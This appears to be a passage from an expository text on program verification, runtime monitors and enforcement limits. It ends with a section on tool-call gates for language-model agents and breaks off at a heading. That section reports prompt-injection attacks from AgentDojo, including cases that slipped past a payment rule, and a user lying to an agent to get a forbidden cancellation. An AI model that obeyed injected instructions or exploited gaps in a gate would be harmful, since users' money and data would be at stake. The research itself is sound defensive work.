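Fijalkow, Lefaucheux and colleagues (2019), in *On the Monniaux Problem in Abstract Interpretation*, study programs that update their variables by linear formulas and choose freely between branches. They prove that no algorithm can decide, for every such program and every safety rule, whether some finite union of polyhedra is an invariant that proves the rule. For simple linear loops, they do find such an algorithm.

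### Checking a claim that someone else supplies

The widening analyser could not find the interval [0, 42], but anyone who has it can check it by going through the loop once. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification* (Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, 2018) makes this difference between finding a claim and checking one precise. It defines an analyser as something that takes a program and returns a claim about it, such as an interval for a variable. A verifier takes a program and a claim and returns "true" or "don't know". By Rice's theorem, unless the claims about behaviour are trivial, no analyser always returns the strongest true claim and no verifier confirms every true claim.

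An analyser can always do the work of a verifier. We run it on the program and check whether the claim it returns implies the one we want to verify. If only finitely many claims are possible, a verifier can also do the work of an analyser, because we can try every claim and keep the strongest one it confirms. (The verifier has to be reasonable, which means that it confirms at least one claim about each program and also confirms what follows from the claims it has confirmed.)

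When there are infinitely many possible claims, no general method can turn every verifier into an equally strong analyser. For example, the possible claims might be "halts on input 0 within n steps", one for each number n, together with an empty claim that is true of every program. A verifier can check any of these by running the program for n steps. An equally strong analyser would have to return the smallest correct n for each program that halts, and the empty claim for each program that doesn't. It would therefore decide halting, so it cannot exist. The verifier in this example is exact, which Rice's theorem allows because the number of steps a program takes is not part of its behaviour.

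George Necula and Peter Lee made practical use of this difference in the 1990s with proof-carrying code. The programmer supplies a formal proof that the program keeps the recipient's rule, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. The programmer has to find the proof, which may take a long time or never succeed. The check always finishes, and the recipient needs to trust only the checker. If someone alters the program in transit, either the check fails or the proof still shows that the altered program keeps the rule. Pérez-Acle notes that such a scheme admits exactly the programs that arrive with valid proofs, and therefore leaves out infinitely many compliant ones.

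Proving that a program halts also often depends on finding the right claim. The standard method, which Turing described in 1949, is to find a whole number that gets smaller in every round of a loop and cannot fall below zero. A loop with such a number must end. In the payment program, the number could be how many of today's requests are still to be handled, provided that the list is finite. Tools called termination provers search for such numbers automatically. To prove that a program runs forever, they look for a set of states that it can enter but never leave. If neither search succeeds, they return "unknown".

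These tools can fail on a loop of only a few lines. One such loop starts with a positive whole number x, halves it if it is even, replaces it with 3x + 1 if it is odd, and stops on reaching 1. The Collatz conjecture, which is still unproved, states that this loop ends for every starting number. SV-COMP, an annual competition for software verification tools, has a termination category, and its scoring discourages guessing. A correct proof scores 2 points, "unknown" scores 0, and a wrong claim of proof loses 32.

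### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux's eBPF facility lets users load small programs into the kernel, for instance to filter network traffic. A faulty program could corrupt the whole system, so a verifier examines each one first. The verifier follows the paths through the program, keeps a range of possible values for each register, and checks that every memory access stays within bounds. The program's author doesn't have to supply a proof. When the verifier reaches a state that an earlier check already covers, it skips the rest of that path. It also limits how many instructions it will examine and rejects any program that exceeds the limit.

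A safe program can fail this check because it is too long, or because the verifier cannot prove that a loop ends or that an index stays in range. Its author then has to rewrite it in a form the verifier can check, much as computing the total first helped the interval analyser. The kernel refuses to load a program that fails, so users who want to run code inside the kernel have to accept the false alarms.

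The verifier is itself a program, so its implementation may contain mistakes even though the method is sound. In 2020 a security researcher found a mistake in how it calculated ranges for 32-bit operations. He exploited it to get the verifier to accept a program that could read and write kernel memory out of bounds.

### Tools that accept misses

Many widely used analysers also give up soundness, at least in part. Benjamin Livshits and colleagues wrote in *In Defense of Soundiness* (2015) that virtually every realistic whole-program analyser deliberately ignores some language features. One such feature is the ability to execute code that the program has assembled as text. To handle this soundly, an analyser would often have to assume that almost anything might happen next, and it would then prove almost nothing. Livshits and colleagues call an analysis "soundy" if it is sound apart from a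 few such gaps, and they ask designers to state those gaps.

Suppose the payment program can load extra code by name while it runs. A soundy analyser might prove that the code it analyses stays within the payment limit, but miss an overpayment in code loaded later. Its proof holds only for programs that don't use the features it ignores, so a user who doesn't know which features those are cannot tell what it establishes.

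Bug finders are designed to establish even less. They look for patterns that usually indicate a mistake, and often suppress doubtful reports so that programmers will read the rest. They can be very useful for finding errors before release. But the absence of reports does not establish that the program keeps any rule, and an author who wants to hide a violation can avoid the patterns.

### What a checker has to admit

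A sound analyser that always finishes must reject some compliant programs, but not all of these rejections matter equally. Pérez-Acle proposes a way to say which ones do. Let P be the set of programs that the rule permits, and let O be the set of programs that the checker is obliged to admit, all of which are in P. The checker admits some set A. It meets its obligations and admits nothing forbidden if

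O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

The checker is free to admit or reject any program that is in P but not in O.

Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that always reaches a decision can achieve this exactly when some decidable set A lies between O and P. If the checker may keep a program waiting forever, a confirmable set is enough. This follows because the set of programs a checker admits is decidable or confirmable, depending on the kind of checker, and any procedure for recognising a suitable set can serve as the checker. If O equals P, the checker must be exact, and for the payment limit neither kind of exact checker exists.

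The company could choose a smaller O. It might promise to admit every program that follows a fixed template, in which the program computes the new total, compares it with 500, pays only if the total passes this check, and doesn't touch the account anywhere else. A checker can recognise the template by reading the program's text. Programmers then know in advance what will be admitted, but a program that keeps to the limit in some other way may be rejected.

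A checker can remain impossible even when infinitely many programs are optional. Suppose each program is submitted with a label, "mandatory" or "optional", and any program may carry either. Infinitely many permitted submissions are then optional, but the checker must still admit every compliant program labelled "mandatory", which is the original impossible task.

To measure how many safe models a crude list excludes, Pérez-Acle examined every deterministic model with three, four or five states, including more than five million with five states. For a rule that forbids some action, the simplest list admits a model only if the action appears nowhere in it. This list never admitted an unsafe model, but the share of safe models it admitted fell from 71.9 per cent to 47.3 per cent as the models grew. He also tested a confidentiality rule, which requires that the published output not depend on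 a secret. The simplest list for that rule admits only models that publish nothing, and the share of safe models it admitted fell from 35.3 per cent to 10.9 per cent.

These losses come from using such simple lists, not from undecidability, since an algorithm can classify models of this size exactly. In a separate test on all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a small language, a set of more careful sound methods settled the safety question for 98.2 per cent and was never wrong.

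A checker that admits a high percentage of compliant programs may also be of little use to the company. For example, a checker that admits only programs without a payment instruction will never let through an overpayment and might admit a large share of all compliant programs, but it would reject every program the company has any use for.

### False alarms in practice

Sound analysers can be usable in practice, despite the common objection that they raise too many false alarms. Rice's theorem does imply infinitely many false alarms, but these are spread over all possible programs, and an engineer needs a verdict on only one program or a family of similar ones. Patrick Cousot's online introduction, *Abstract Interpretation*, accepts that complete tools are impossible but says that industry has used analysers with "very few or no false alarms" for particular families of programs and properties.

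The best-known of these is Astrée, which Cousot's group in Paris built to look for run-time errors in C programs, such as division by zero or reading past the end of an array. Its designers began with aircraft control software that had been in service for years without such an error. A general-purpose analyser raised about 1,200 false alarms on a program of about 75,000 lines. The designers traced the alarms to their causes and added descriptions suited to this kind of code, including bounds on sums and differences of variables, until 11 remained. In 2003 Astrée proved that the primary flight-control software of the Airbus A340, which has 132,000 lines of C, had no run-time errors.

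This success depended on years of expert work and on an unusually disciplined kind of program. The objection is stronger for ordinary commercial code. The founders of Coverity, a company that sells a bug finder, wrote in 2010 that users start to ignore a tool when more than about 30 per cent of its reports are false. Even a sound analyser is useful only if people read its reports or if, like the eBPF verifier, it can refuse to let the program run.

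When there are many alarms, engineers can reduce them by rewriting the program, supplying an invariant that the analyser failed to find, or adding a check that blocks the doubtful payment while the program runs. They can also run a fast, imprecise analysis first and use a slower, more exact one only for the questions that remain. Monniaux's group did this for caches, and on many of their examples the exact analysis saved more time than it took, because its more precise answers left fewer cases for the later calculation of running time.

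A false alarm may still do harm if it leads to a rejection. Amer and colleagues warn that blocking more is not always safer, because a checker may block the remedy for an existing danger. If the payment program in use has a fault and the analyser rejects the corrected version, the company keeps running the faulty one until somebody rewrites the correction in a form the analyser can prove.

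## Watching a running program: what a finite record can settle

The payment company can also watch what the program does as it runs, which doesn't require its code. A monitor reads the trace while the program produces it. To check the payment limit, the monitor keeps a total for each date and reports a violation as soon as a total passes 500 dollars. The money has already been sent by then, unless the monitor can also block payments.

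Rice's theorem does not rule out monitoring, which is an easier problem. The theorem concerns whether a program could ever break the rule, on any input and at any time, while a monitor checks only whether this run has broken it so far. That takes some arithmetic on a finite list of payments. Consider the program R from the proof of the theorem, which silently runs a machine M and pays 501 dollars if M halts. No general method, including a monitor, can tell in advance which programs of this kind will overpay, but for every one of them a monitor correctly reports a violation if the payment appears and reports nothing before then.

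### Three verdicts

If a monitor has found no violation, the run may be unable to break the rule any more, or it may simply not have broken it yet. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would blur this difference. They use three:

- "violated" if every continuation of the trace breaks the rule
- "satisfied for good" if every continuation keeps it
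- "undetermined" if some continuations keep it and others break it

A continuation here is any sequence of further actions, whether or not this program could perform it, since the monitor has no information about the program. No later action can change a verdict of "violated" or "satisfied for good".

Take the rule that the program must make no payment before it has loaded the list of blocked accounts. This is a safety property, and its monitor has three states:

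| State | Verdict | If the program loads the list | If the program pays | After any other action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | undetermined | go to Kept | go to Broken | stay |
| Kept | satisfied for good | stay | stay | stay |
| Broken | violated | stay | stay | stay |

Suppose the program reads a request, loads the list and pays 200 dollars. The verdict is "undetermined" after it reads the request and "satisfied for good" once it loads the list. If the program instead reads the request and pays the 200 dollars before loading the list, the verdict becomes "violated" at the payment and stays that way.

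The example adapts one from Bauer and colleagues, in which a C++ program must not start a new thread before it has finished initialising. Their rule also requires the program to initialise eventually, but this makes no difference to the monitor because no finite trace can show that the program will never initialise.

For the payment limit, the verdict "satisfied for good" never occurs, because the program's next payments may exceed the limit as long as it can still act. The monitor may also need unlimited memory, since it has to keep a total for every date on which a payment might still fall. If the trace marks the start of each day and the program only makes payments dated that day, 502 states are enough, one for each total from 0 to 500 and one for "broken".

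Bauer and colleagues generate monitors automatically from rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Their algorithm builds one automaton that accepts the infinite traces that keep the rule and another that accepts those that break it. After each action, it works out which states each automaton could be in and ignores any state from which no continuation would be accepted. The verdict is "violated" if the first automaton has no states left, and "satisfied for good" if the second has none. In the worst case, the number of states in the monitor grows doubly exponentially with the length of the rule. The algorithm always finishes, because it analyses a rule with a finite automaton and not an arbitrary program.

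### When a final verdict remains possible

Under some rules, a run can reach a point after which no continuation would produce a final verdict. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace that ends at such a point "ugly." Following a definition that Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks introduced in 2006, they call a rule monitorable if it has no ugly traces, which means that every finite trace has some continuation that would produce a final verdict.

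Every safety property is monitorable. If the verdict is still "undetermined", some continuation violates the property, and a finite part of that continuation is enough to show the violation.

Monitorable rules need not be safety properties. Suppose a program must never overpay and must eventually pay every valid request. This rule is monitorable because an overpayment is always possible and would show that the rule was broken. But if the program never overpays, the monitor reports "undetermined" forever, whether the program keeps the rule by paying every valid request or breaks it by ignoring one forever. Bauer and colleagues make the same point with a more artificial formula. Monitorability guarantees only that a verdict stays possible, so the monitor may never reach one.

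A stronger requirement is that the monitor eventually report every violation and every case of compliance. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) shows that, when runs may be finite or infinite, only trivial rules allow this. In practice one has to settle for reporting one or the other, and for the payment limit the monitor reports violations.

### Requests that may wait forever

The rule that the program eventually pays every valid request is not monitorable. After any finite trace, the program could pay all outstanding requests and every later one, which would satisfy the rule. Or a new valid request could arrive and the program could never pay anything again, which would break it. Every finite trace is therefore ugly, including the empty one, and a monitor for this rule would always report "undetermined".

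Other rules fail the definition but are still worth watching. For example, a rule might require the program either to make an audit entry as its first action or to eventually pay every request. If the first action is an audit entry, the rule is permanently satisfied, but any other first action makes the trace ugly. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, classifies a rule of this form as not monitorable, although a monitor might settle it within one step. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses weak monitorability, a looser notion that researchers introduced for such cases.

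In *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, Fischer (2025) proposes replacing final verdicts with predictions for systems whose behaviour is partly random. The monitor predicts whether the run will satisfy the rule and attaches a confidence score. The prediction is guaranteed to become correct eventually, and from then on the confidence grows without limit. This is more useful than a permanent "undetermined", but no single prediction is final.

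The company can also add a deadline to the rule, for example that the program must pay every valid request within 30 days. The monitor starts a clock when a request arrives and reports a violation if 30 days pass without a payment. Any violation now shows in a finite part of the trace, so the new rule is a safety property. The monitor needs its own timer because, once the program stops acting, there are no actions for the monitor to react to. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart construct three-verdict monitors for timed rules in *Monitoring of real-time properties*.

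The new rule is stricter than the old one, because a program that pays on day 31 misses the deadline even though it has eventually paid. The verdict "violated" therefore does not show that the request would never have been paid, so the company should choose a limit beyond which it would regard the delay itself as a failure. The deadline rule also cannot be permanently satisfied while new requests may still arrive.

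### What finite records can establish about a program

Monitorability concerns a single run. We can similarly ask what observation can confirm about a program's behaviour over all its inputs. Pérez-Acle answers this exactly for rules that depend only on visible actions and their order.

A finite record lists finitely many inputs and, for each, a finite sequence of actions. A program matches the record if its trace on each listed input begins with the actions listed for that input. Pérez-Acle proves that a category of programs is confirmable exactly when some algorithm can list a collection of finite records such that a program is in the category if and only if it matches at least one of them.

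Suppose an algorithm can list finite records of inputs and outputs such that a program belongs to a category exactly when it matches at least one record. We can then confirm that a program belongs by running it on the inputs in the records, a few steps at a time, until it matches one. No such algorithm exists for the category of programs that, on a given input, print the description of a machine that never halts. A program's output on that input is enough to place it in the category, but no algorithm can list the right records, because no algorithm can confirm non-halting for every machine that never halts.

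The other direction of the proof shows that a confirmable category must meet two conditions. One is that adding behavior to a program in the category never takes it out. Suppose instead that p is in the category but q, which does everything p does and more, is not. We can write a program that acts like p while silently running a machine M, and continues like q if M halts. This program is in the category exactly when M never halts, so a procedure that confirmed membership would also confirm that M runs forever.

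The other condition is that some finite part of each member's behaviour must be enough for membership. If no finite part of p's behaviour were enough, we could write a program that acts like p but stops acting if M halts, so that in that case it acts on only finitely many inputs. Again, this program would be in the category exactly when M never halts. When a category is confirmable, we can also list the finite records that are enough for membership. For each finite record, we write a program that performs only those actions, and we list the record if the procedure confirms that program.

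The theorem is closely related to the Rice–Shapiro theorem, an older result about the values that programs compute. The newer theorem is more useful here because it covers actions such as payments and makes rules quick to sort.

If the rule is that the program never pays the same request twice, violations can be confirmed but compliance cannot, as with the payment limit. Any violation fits in a finite record, made up of an input file and a trace with two payments for one request, and an algorithm can list all such records. A program that does nothing complies, but adding behavior to it can break the rule.

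Neither compliance nor violation can be confirmed for the rule that the program eventually pays every request, and the theorem proves this more briefly than the two constructions described earlier. Compliance cannot be confirmed because a record covers only finitely many requests. Violation cannot be confirmed because the silent program breaks the rule, but a program that does more can keep it.

The rule that the program must write an audit entry on a given test input gives the opposite result from the rule against paying twice. A finite trace that contains the entry establishes compliance, and nothing the program does later can undo it. A finite trace without the entry doesn't establish a violation, because the program may still write it later.

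Pérez-Acle concludes from this that if compliance has to be certifiable, the rule should require something the program visibly does. This is sound advice, but following it may change what the company learns. A program can write the audit entry on the test input and overpay on every other input. If the rule requires an entry on every input, a record can no longer confirm compliance, because it covers only finitely many inputs.

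A long enough test run can settle whether a program followed a rule with a step limit. The theorem does not cover such rules because it assumes an observer without a clock.

### Rules that compare runs

Some rules cannot be checked on a single run. Suppose the program publishes a daily summary that must not reveal whether a certain customer is bankrupt. One summary cannot show whether the program follows this rule, because the program might have published the same summary whether or not the customer was bankrupt. We have to compare two runs that are identical except that the customer is bankrupt in one and solvent in the other. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named rules of this kind hyperproperties. A hyperproperty applies to the set of all traces a program can produce, whereas an ordinary rule applies to each trace separately.

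*Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) shows that what a monitor can establish depends on how a rule compares runs. If a rule requires all runs to agree at every step, two runs that differ prove a violation, but no number of agreeing runs proves compliance, since the next one may differ. Another rule may require every run to have a partner with a different secret and the same published output, so that a reader can never infer the secret. A run with no partner so far may still get one later, and even if every observed run has a partner, a new run may lack one. Stucki and colleagues prove that for a large class of such rules, a monitor without information about the program can never reach a final verdict.

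Pérez-Acle studies secrecy for a reader who sees the published values in order but not when they appear. Two runs with different secrets must publish the same complete sequence. If the third value is 7 in one run and 8 in the other, the program has leaked the secret. If one run has published three values and the other has published only the first two, the record doesn't settle whether the program leaks, because the third value may still come. For example, a program could publish 0 at once for one value of the secret, and for the other value publish 0 only after a machine M halts. It leaks exactly when M never halts, so leaks are not confirmable. Compliance isn't confirmable either, because sequences that agree so far may differ later.

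One of Pérez-Acle's simulations shows the effect on testing. He ran the 2.2 million random programs described earlier once with each value of a one-bit secret, stopped them after a fixed number of steps and rejected any program whose two published sequences differed at that point. With 128 steps or more, the test missed no leaks among the programs whose true behaviour he could establish. But at every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps, it also rejected between 0.03 and 0.37 per cent of the compliant programs, depending on their length. Raising the limit did not steadily reduce these false alarms: there were 5,433 at 1,024 steps and 5,434 at 4,096.

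All of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs, but at different speeds, so wherever the test stopped, one run had published more of the sequence than the other. The test made no errors on the 305,340 compliant programs that halted in both runs within the limit.

A different test could avoid these false alarms by rejecting a program only when the two runs publish conflicting values at the same position. But it would miss programs that leak by stopping their output for one value of the secret. Whether the programs behind the false alarms are harmless also depends on the reader, because someone with a clock could learn the secret from how fast those programs publish.

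### Adding facts about the program

So far the monitor has had to allow for every conceivable continuation of the trace. If we know the program cannot produce some of them, the monitor can reach verdicts that the trace alone could not justify.

Bollig gives the example of a system that at some point produces either an error or a particular signal, and after that produces neither. Once the signal appears, a monitor with this information can report that no error will ever occur. Similarly, a static analyser might prove that the payment program makes no payments after writing "account closed". If the program has stayed within the limit when that entry appears, the monitor can report "satisfied for good". When a system has finitely many states and the rule is written in temporal logic, an algorithm can build such a monitor and decide whether the rule is monitorable for that system.

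The monitor's "final" verdict depends on the fact behind it. If that fact comes from a soundy analyser, a gap in the analysis can make the verdict wrong.

Stucki and colleagues use static analysis during the run to check a privacy rule called data minimisation, under which a program should collect only data that affects its output. Suppose the payment program collects each customer's date of birth but never uses it. A monitor may observe that two customers with different dates of birth receive the same treatment, but this does not prove a violation, because the dates might matter for customers with other requests. The monitor therefore passes the two dates to an analyser, which tries to prove that the output would be the same for both dates whatever the other data were. If the analyser succeeds, the program has broken the rule. Otherwise, the verdict remains "undetermined". A monitor that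 observed only inputs and outputs could not have detected this violation if the range of possible inputs was infinite.

Undecidability returns when a monitor has complete information, including the program's text and input. A deterministic program with a fixed input has only one possible continuation, so its text and input settle in principle whether it will ever halt. Halting is then monitorable by definition, but computing the verdict means solving the halting problem. Stucki and colleagues therefore distinguish rules that are monitorable in principle from rules for which an algorithm can produce the verdicts. A monitor that uses the program's text can reach more verdicts than one that only observes the run, but for some programs it must return "undetermined" even though the text and input allow only one outcome.

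## Stopping a program before it breaks a rule

The monitor in the last section reports an overpayment after the money has gone. If every payment has to pass through the monitor on its way to the bank, the monitor can refuse the payment instead. Suppose the program only makes payments dated the current day. The monitor then needs a single counter:

```
at the start of each day:
    total = 0
when the program asks to pay amount:
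    if total + amount <= 500:
        total = total + amount
        send the payment
    else:
        refuse the payment
```

If the program requests payments of 200, 250 and 100 dollars on one day, the monitor sends the first two and blocks the third, which would bring the total to 550. A later request for 50 dollars would still go through.

This monitor is sound, because the payments it sends never add up to more than 500 dollars in a day. It is also complete. Until the first refusal, its counter equals the amount the program has asked to pay that day, so it refuses a payment only if the program would have overpaid.

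Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide from the code alone, for every program, whether the program keeps the limit. The monitor still enforces the limit exactly, because it needs only one addition and one comparison for each payment. If the program R from the proof of that theorem ever attempts its payment of 501 dollars, the monitor blocks the payment, so nobody has to find out beforehand whether R will attempt it.

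The program is certain to stay within the limit only when it runs with the monitor. A long run in which the monitor refuses nothing doesn't show that the program would do so on its own.

### Monitors that can only halt a program

Fred Schneider set out the first formal theory of such monitors in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000). He considered monitors that can only halt a program before its next action and showed that they can enforce only safety properties.

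*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) gives a short argument for this. A complete monitor must allow every action in a compliant run. Suppose the rule is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation to the customer. If the monitor allows a payment, the program may never send the confirmation, but if it halts the program before the payment, it may stop a run that would have complied. A safety property never creates this dilemma, because no later action can repair a violation.

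Mahesh Viswanathan added a second condition, that an algorithm must be able to tell whether a finite trace has already broken the rule. Ligatti and colleagues find only one rule that meets both conditions but that no sound monitor can enforce. That rule forbids everything, including doing nothing, so even a program halted at the start would break it.

Hamlen and colleagues compare monitors with exact checkers that examine a program before it runs. Such checkers can enforce exactly the decidable properties. A monitor that can read the program's text can enforce nearly all of these by making the same check when the program is loaded, and it can also enforce some undecidable properties. One of their examples is the rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk that holds the code for starting the computer. A monitor can enforce this rule by stopping the program when it is about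 to write there.

Checks made in advance still have practical advantages. They don't slow the program down, and they find a fault before any work has begun. A monitor may stop a program partway through a job, and somebody then has to undo the work already done.

### Rewriting the program

We can also use a rewriter to build the check into the program before running it. Hamlen and colleagues require that the rewriter always finish, that the rewritten program follow the rule, and that it behave equivalently to the original if the original already followed the rule. For the payment limit, the rewriter adds the counter and puts the test before every payment instruction. It must store the counter where the original code cannot change it.

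Rewriting can enforce some rules that no monitor can. Suppose a directory contains a secret file, and an untrusted program must behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. To detect a violation, a monitor would have to compare the run with another in which the file is missing. Even if both run side by side, one may take far longer to reach its next action, and the monitor can't determine how long to wait. A rewriter instead removes the file from every directory listing the program receives. This leaves the program's behaviour unchanged if it would have ignored the file and prevents it from reacting to the file otherwise, so the rewriter doesn't need to determine which is the case.

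No rewriter can enforce the rule that a program must halt on at least one input. Suppose one could. Given any program M, we write a program M′ that takes a number i and an input x, runs M on x for i steps, and halts if M has halted by then. Otherwise, M′ loops forever. The rewriter turns M′ into a program that halts on some input i and x, which we can find by running the new program on more and more inputs for more and more steps. We then run M on x for i steps.

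If M halts on this input, we know it halts on at least one input. If it doesn't, M′ loops on this input while the rewritten version halts. The rewriter has then changed the behaviour of M′, which it may do only if M′ broke the rule, so M halts on no input. We could therefore decide, for every program, whether it halts on any input, which no algorithm can do.

### Holding actions back

Some monitors can suppress an action or insert one of their own. Ligatti and colleagues model them as edit automata and prove that they can enforce more than safety properties. To enforce the confirmation rule, such a monitor holds each payment until the program tries to send the confirmation, then releases both in order. If the program never tries, the payment never goes out. A compliant program's payments all reach the bank, but later than they would without the monitor.

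The method works for what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties. An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when the actions so far satisfy the rule at infinitely many points in the run. At each of these points, the monitor can release everything it has held back. The class includes every safety property, some liveness properties and some properties that are neither.

A monitor can hold a payment back only if the program can continue without it. A program that waits for the bank's receipt before writing the confirmation would wait forever. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) therefore studies monitors that must decide on each action immediately and can't undo it. These monitors can't enforce the confirmation rule, for the same reason that monitors limited to halting programs can't.

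### When a check comes too late

McCann (2026), in *Intent-Driven Computing*, objects that runtime monitors observe effects after they happen, when the damage may already be done. This is true of monitors that read logs, including the one in the last section, but not of a monitor that checks each payment before sending it.

McCann proposes building checks of this kind into a programming language. Its programs can perform any computation, but the language has no instruction that sends money, writes a file or contacts another computer. A program can only produce a description of a proposed action. A separate interpreter then allows the action, denies it or refers it to somebody else, and records the decision. McCann used the proof assistant Rocq to prove that programs in a formal model of the language have no other way to act. McCann acknowledges that an algorithm can trivially apply a decidable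 rule to a finite description. The difficult part is closing every other route to the outside world, and most existing languages leave such routes open.

A check before every action can still come too late if the monitor can't block the action that does the damage. Hamlen and colleagues describe a service that lends a resource to one program at a time and can't take it back. When a program announces that it has finished, the service lends the resource to another. The rule is that a program must never use the resource after this announcement. A monitor can easily recognise such a use, but by then two programs may be using the resource at once, and the service can't stop either of them. To prevent this, the monitor would have to block the false announcement, and no algorithm can predict for every program whether it will use the resource again.

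The example shows that Schneider's and Viswanathan's conditions give only an upper bound on the rules that monitors can enforce. The conditions ensure that a monitor can recognise a violation from a finite trace, and researchers had wrongly taken them to describe the enforceable rules exactly. The resource rule meets the conditions, but the monitor recognises the violation too late to prevent it. Hamlen and colleagues add the requirement that a rewriter can also enforce the rule. The whole rewritten program must then obey the rule, including when the monitor intervenes, so a monitor that can only halt programs cannot enforce a rule that programs must never halt.

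Deadlines are difficult for a similar reason. In 2013 David Basin and colleagues distinguished actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the passing of time. A monitor can enforce "pay nothing before 1 June" by refusing early payments. But if a request must be paid within 30 days and the program does nothing, the monitor has no action to refuse when the deadline passes. The 30-day rule is a safety property, as the last section explained, yet a monitor that can only block actions cannot enforce it. A monitor that can make payments itself could pay just before the deadline if the account has enough money.

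### Exact monitors

Amer and colleagues consider a monitor that can see every action and stop any of them. They describe a rule by the set of finite traces it forbids. The empty trace is never forbidden, and once a trace is forbidden, so is every continuation of it. Before each action, the monitor receives the trace so far with the proposed action added, and must answer "allow" or "stop" in finite time. Amer and colleagues prove that an exact monitor exists if and only if the set of forbidden traces is decidable.

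If an algorithm decides the set of forbidden finite traces, a monitor can be exact by running that algorithm before each action. Conversely, an exact monitor can be used to decide whether a finite trace is forbidden. We give it the trace one action at a time, and the trace is forbidden exactly when the monitor stops an action. Therefore, if the set is undecidable, every sound monitor blocks infinitely many permitted traces, and every complete monitor allows infinitely many forbidden ones.

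The payment limit passes this test because an algorithm can add up the payments for each day. A rule against paying accounts on a blocked list is even simpler, because the monitor only has to check whether the next payment goes to an account on the list.

Exact enforcement may be impossible when a rule forbids delivering certain texts. Suppose the payment program can write scripts and send them to a bank computer that runs them. The company forbids the program to send any script that would ever overpay. Writing a file and sending it are ordinary actions, so the monitor has to judge the script itself, and by Rice's theorem no algorithm can do that correctly for every script. Amer and colleagues prove that whenever the set of forbidden texts is undecidable, no monitor can exactly enforce a rule against delivering them.

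The company can avoid this problem by putting the monitor at the bank, where it checks each payment the script tries to make. The violation is then an action again, so the counter is enough. This doesn't work if the recipient is a person who reads a message and then does something no monitor can see or stop.

### Gates for language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that perform actions such as sending an email, cancelling a booking or transferring money. The software that runs the agent can check each call before executing it. Developers call such a check a gate or guardrail.

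Ray uses the example of an assistant with three rules. It must not send any recipient more than a fixed amount of money in a day, must send nothing after the user withdraws permission, and must not email personal data to anyone who isn't on an approved list. To enforce the spending cap, the gate needs a counter for each recipient and day, and a clock that the agent can't change. To enforce the second rule, it only needs to record whether the user has withdrawn permission. The rule about personal data is harder to enforce, because somebody or something has to judge what a text contains.

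When a gate can reliably check the conditions in a rule, Ray's result resembles the exact-monitor theorem. The gate can enforce exactly those safety properties that permit at least one run and whose permitted traces it can recognise with its kind of memory. But analysing the rules themselves can be undecidable. If rules may use two counters that go up and down and can be tested for zero, no algorithm can tell, for every set of rules, whether the set ever forbids anything. Ray describes a more restricted rule language for which an algorithm can tell. Its counters only go up, and rules compare them only with fixed numbers, which is enough for spending caps.

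Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, tested whether a gate makes an agent more useful or only more restricted. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents. The agent has the airline's policy as text, but the booking tools carry out any well-formed call, even one the policy forbids. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In 78 per cent of its failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error.

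Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates that inspect the database before the agent changes it. The gates check whether the fare rules allow a cancellation, whether a baggage change is correct, whether the number of passengers stays the same, and whether the agent has read the record it is about to change. With the gates, the success rate rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent over 250 runs, and from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent in a repeat with 750 runs.

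Almost all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. In an audit that compared refusals with the correct solution to each task, all 161 of its refusals were right. Only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 refusals were right, and the other 40 blocked a correct change. Both gates apply their code in the same way every time, so the baggage gate's errors came from how its code expressed the policy. The exact-monitor theorem does not rule out such errors, because it applies to whatever rule the monitor is given.

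The gates were also designed to let a call through if their own code crashed. This avoids some false alarms but makes the gates unsound. A company that must never overpay would want a crashed gate to block the call instead.

A blocked agent may still fail to find a permitted way to finish its task. On one task, the same gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which failed all five times. Gates helped on another task, where the user lied to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates succeeded in all 16 runs because the gate checked the database, not the user's story. No setup without gates succeeded more than once in 16 runs.

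GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also improved, from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but nobody has repeated that experiment. The gates brought no improvement in a retail version of the benchmark, where the tools already reject many forbidden calls. Reddy and colleagues tested the gates on the same tasks they had written them for, so the benefit on new tasks could be smaller.

Somebody has to write such gates for every new policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), from the company Corners, uses a language model to extract rules from the written policy, then checks them for defects with ordinary code. One clause required the agent to authenticate the user before doing anything else. The model turned it into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two needed for authentication, until the user was authenticated. Other rules depended on information that the tool call doesn't contain. The automatic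 checks repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the candidate rules for the airline and 13 per cent for the retailer.

With the resulting gates, the share of data-changing calls that broke the policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent in the airline tasks and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent in the retail tasks. The number of compliant data-changing calls fell slightly in the airline tasks, from 119 to 113, and rose in the retail tasks, from 423 to 542. The size of the improvement depends on how strictly one reads the policy's requirement for user confirmation. On a more lenient reading, only 36.8 per cent of the airline agent's calls broke the policy without the gate.

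Yu and colleagues also used the banking tasks of AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text that the agent reads may contain an attacker's instructions. Without a gate, 46.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, while none of 288 succeeded with one. The main rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. It also blocks a legitimate payment when the account number appears only on the bill, and success on tasks without attacks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 per cent. In 8 of the 288 attacks, the agent still made a payment that the attacker had asked for, which the rule permitted because the account was in the transaction history.

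### When the gate relies on a judge

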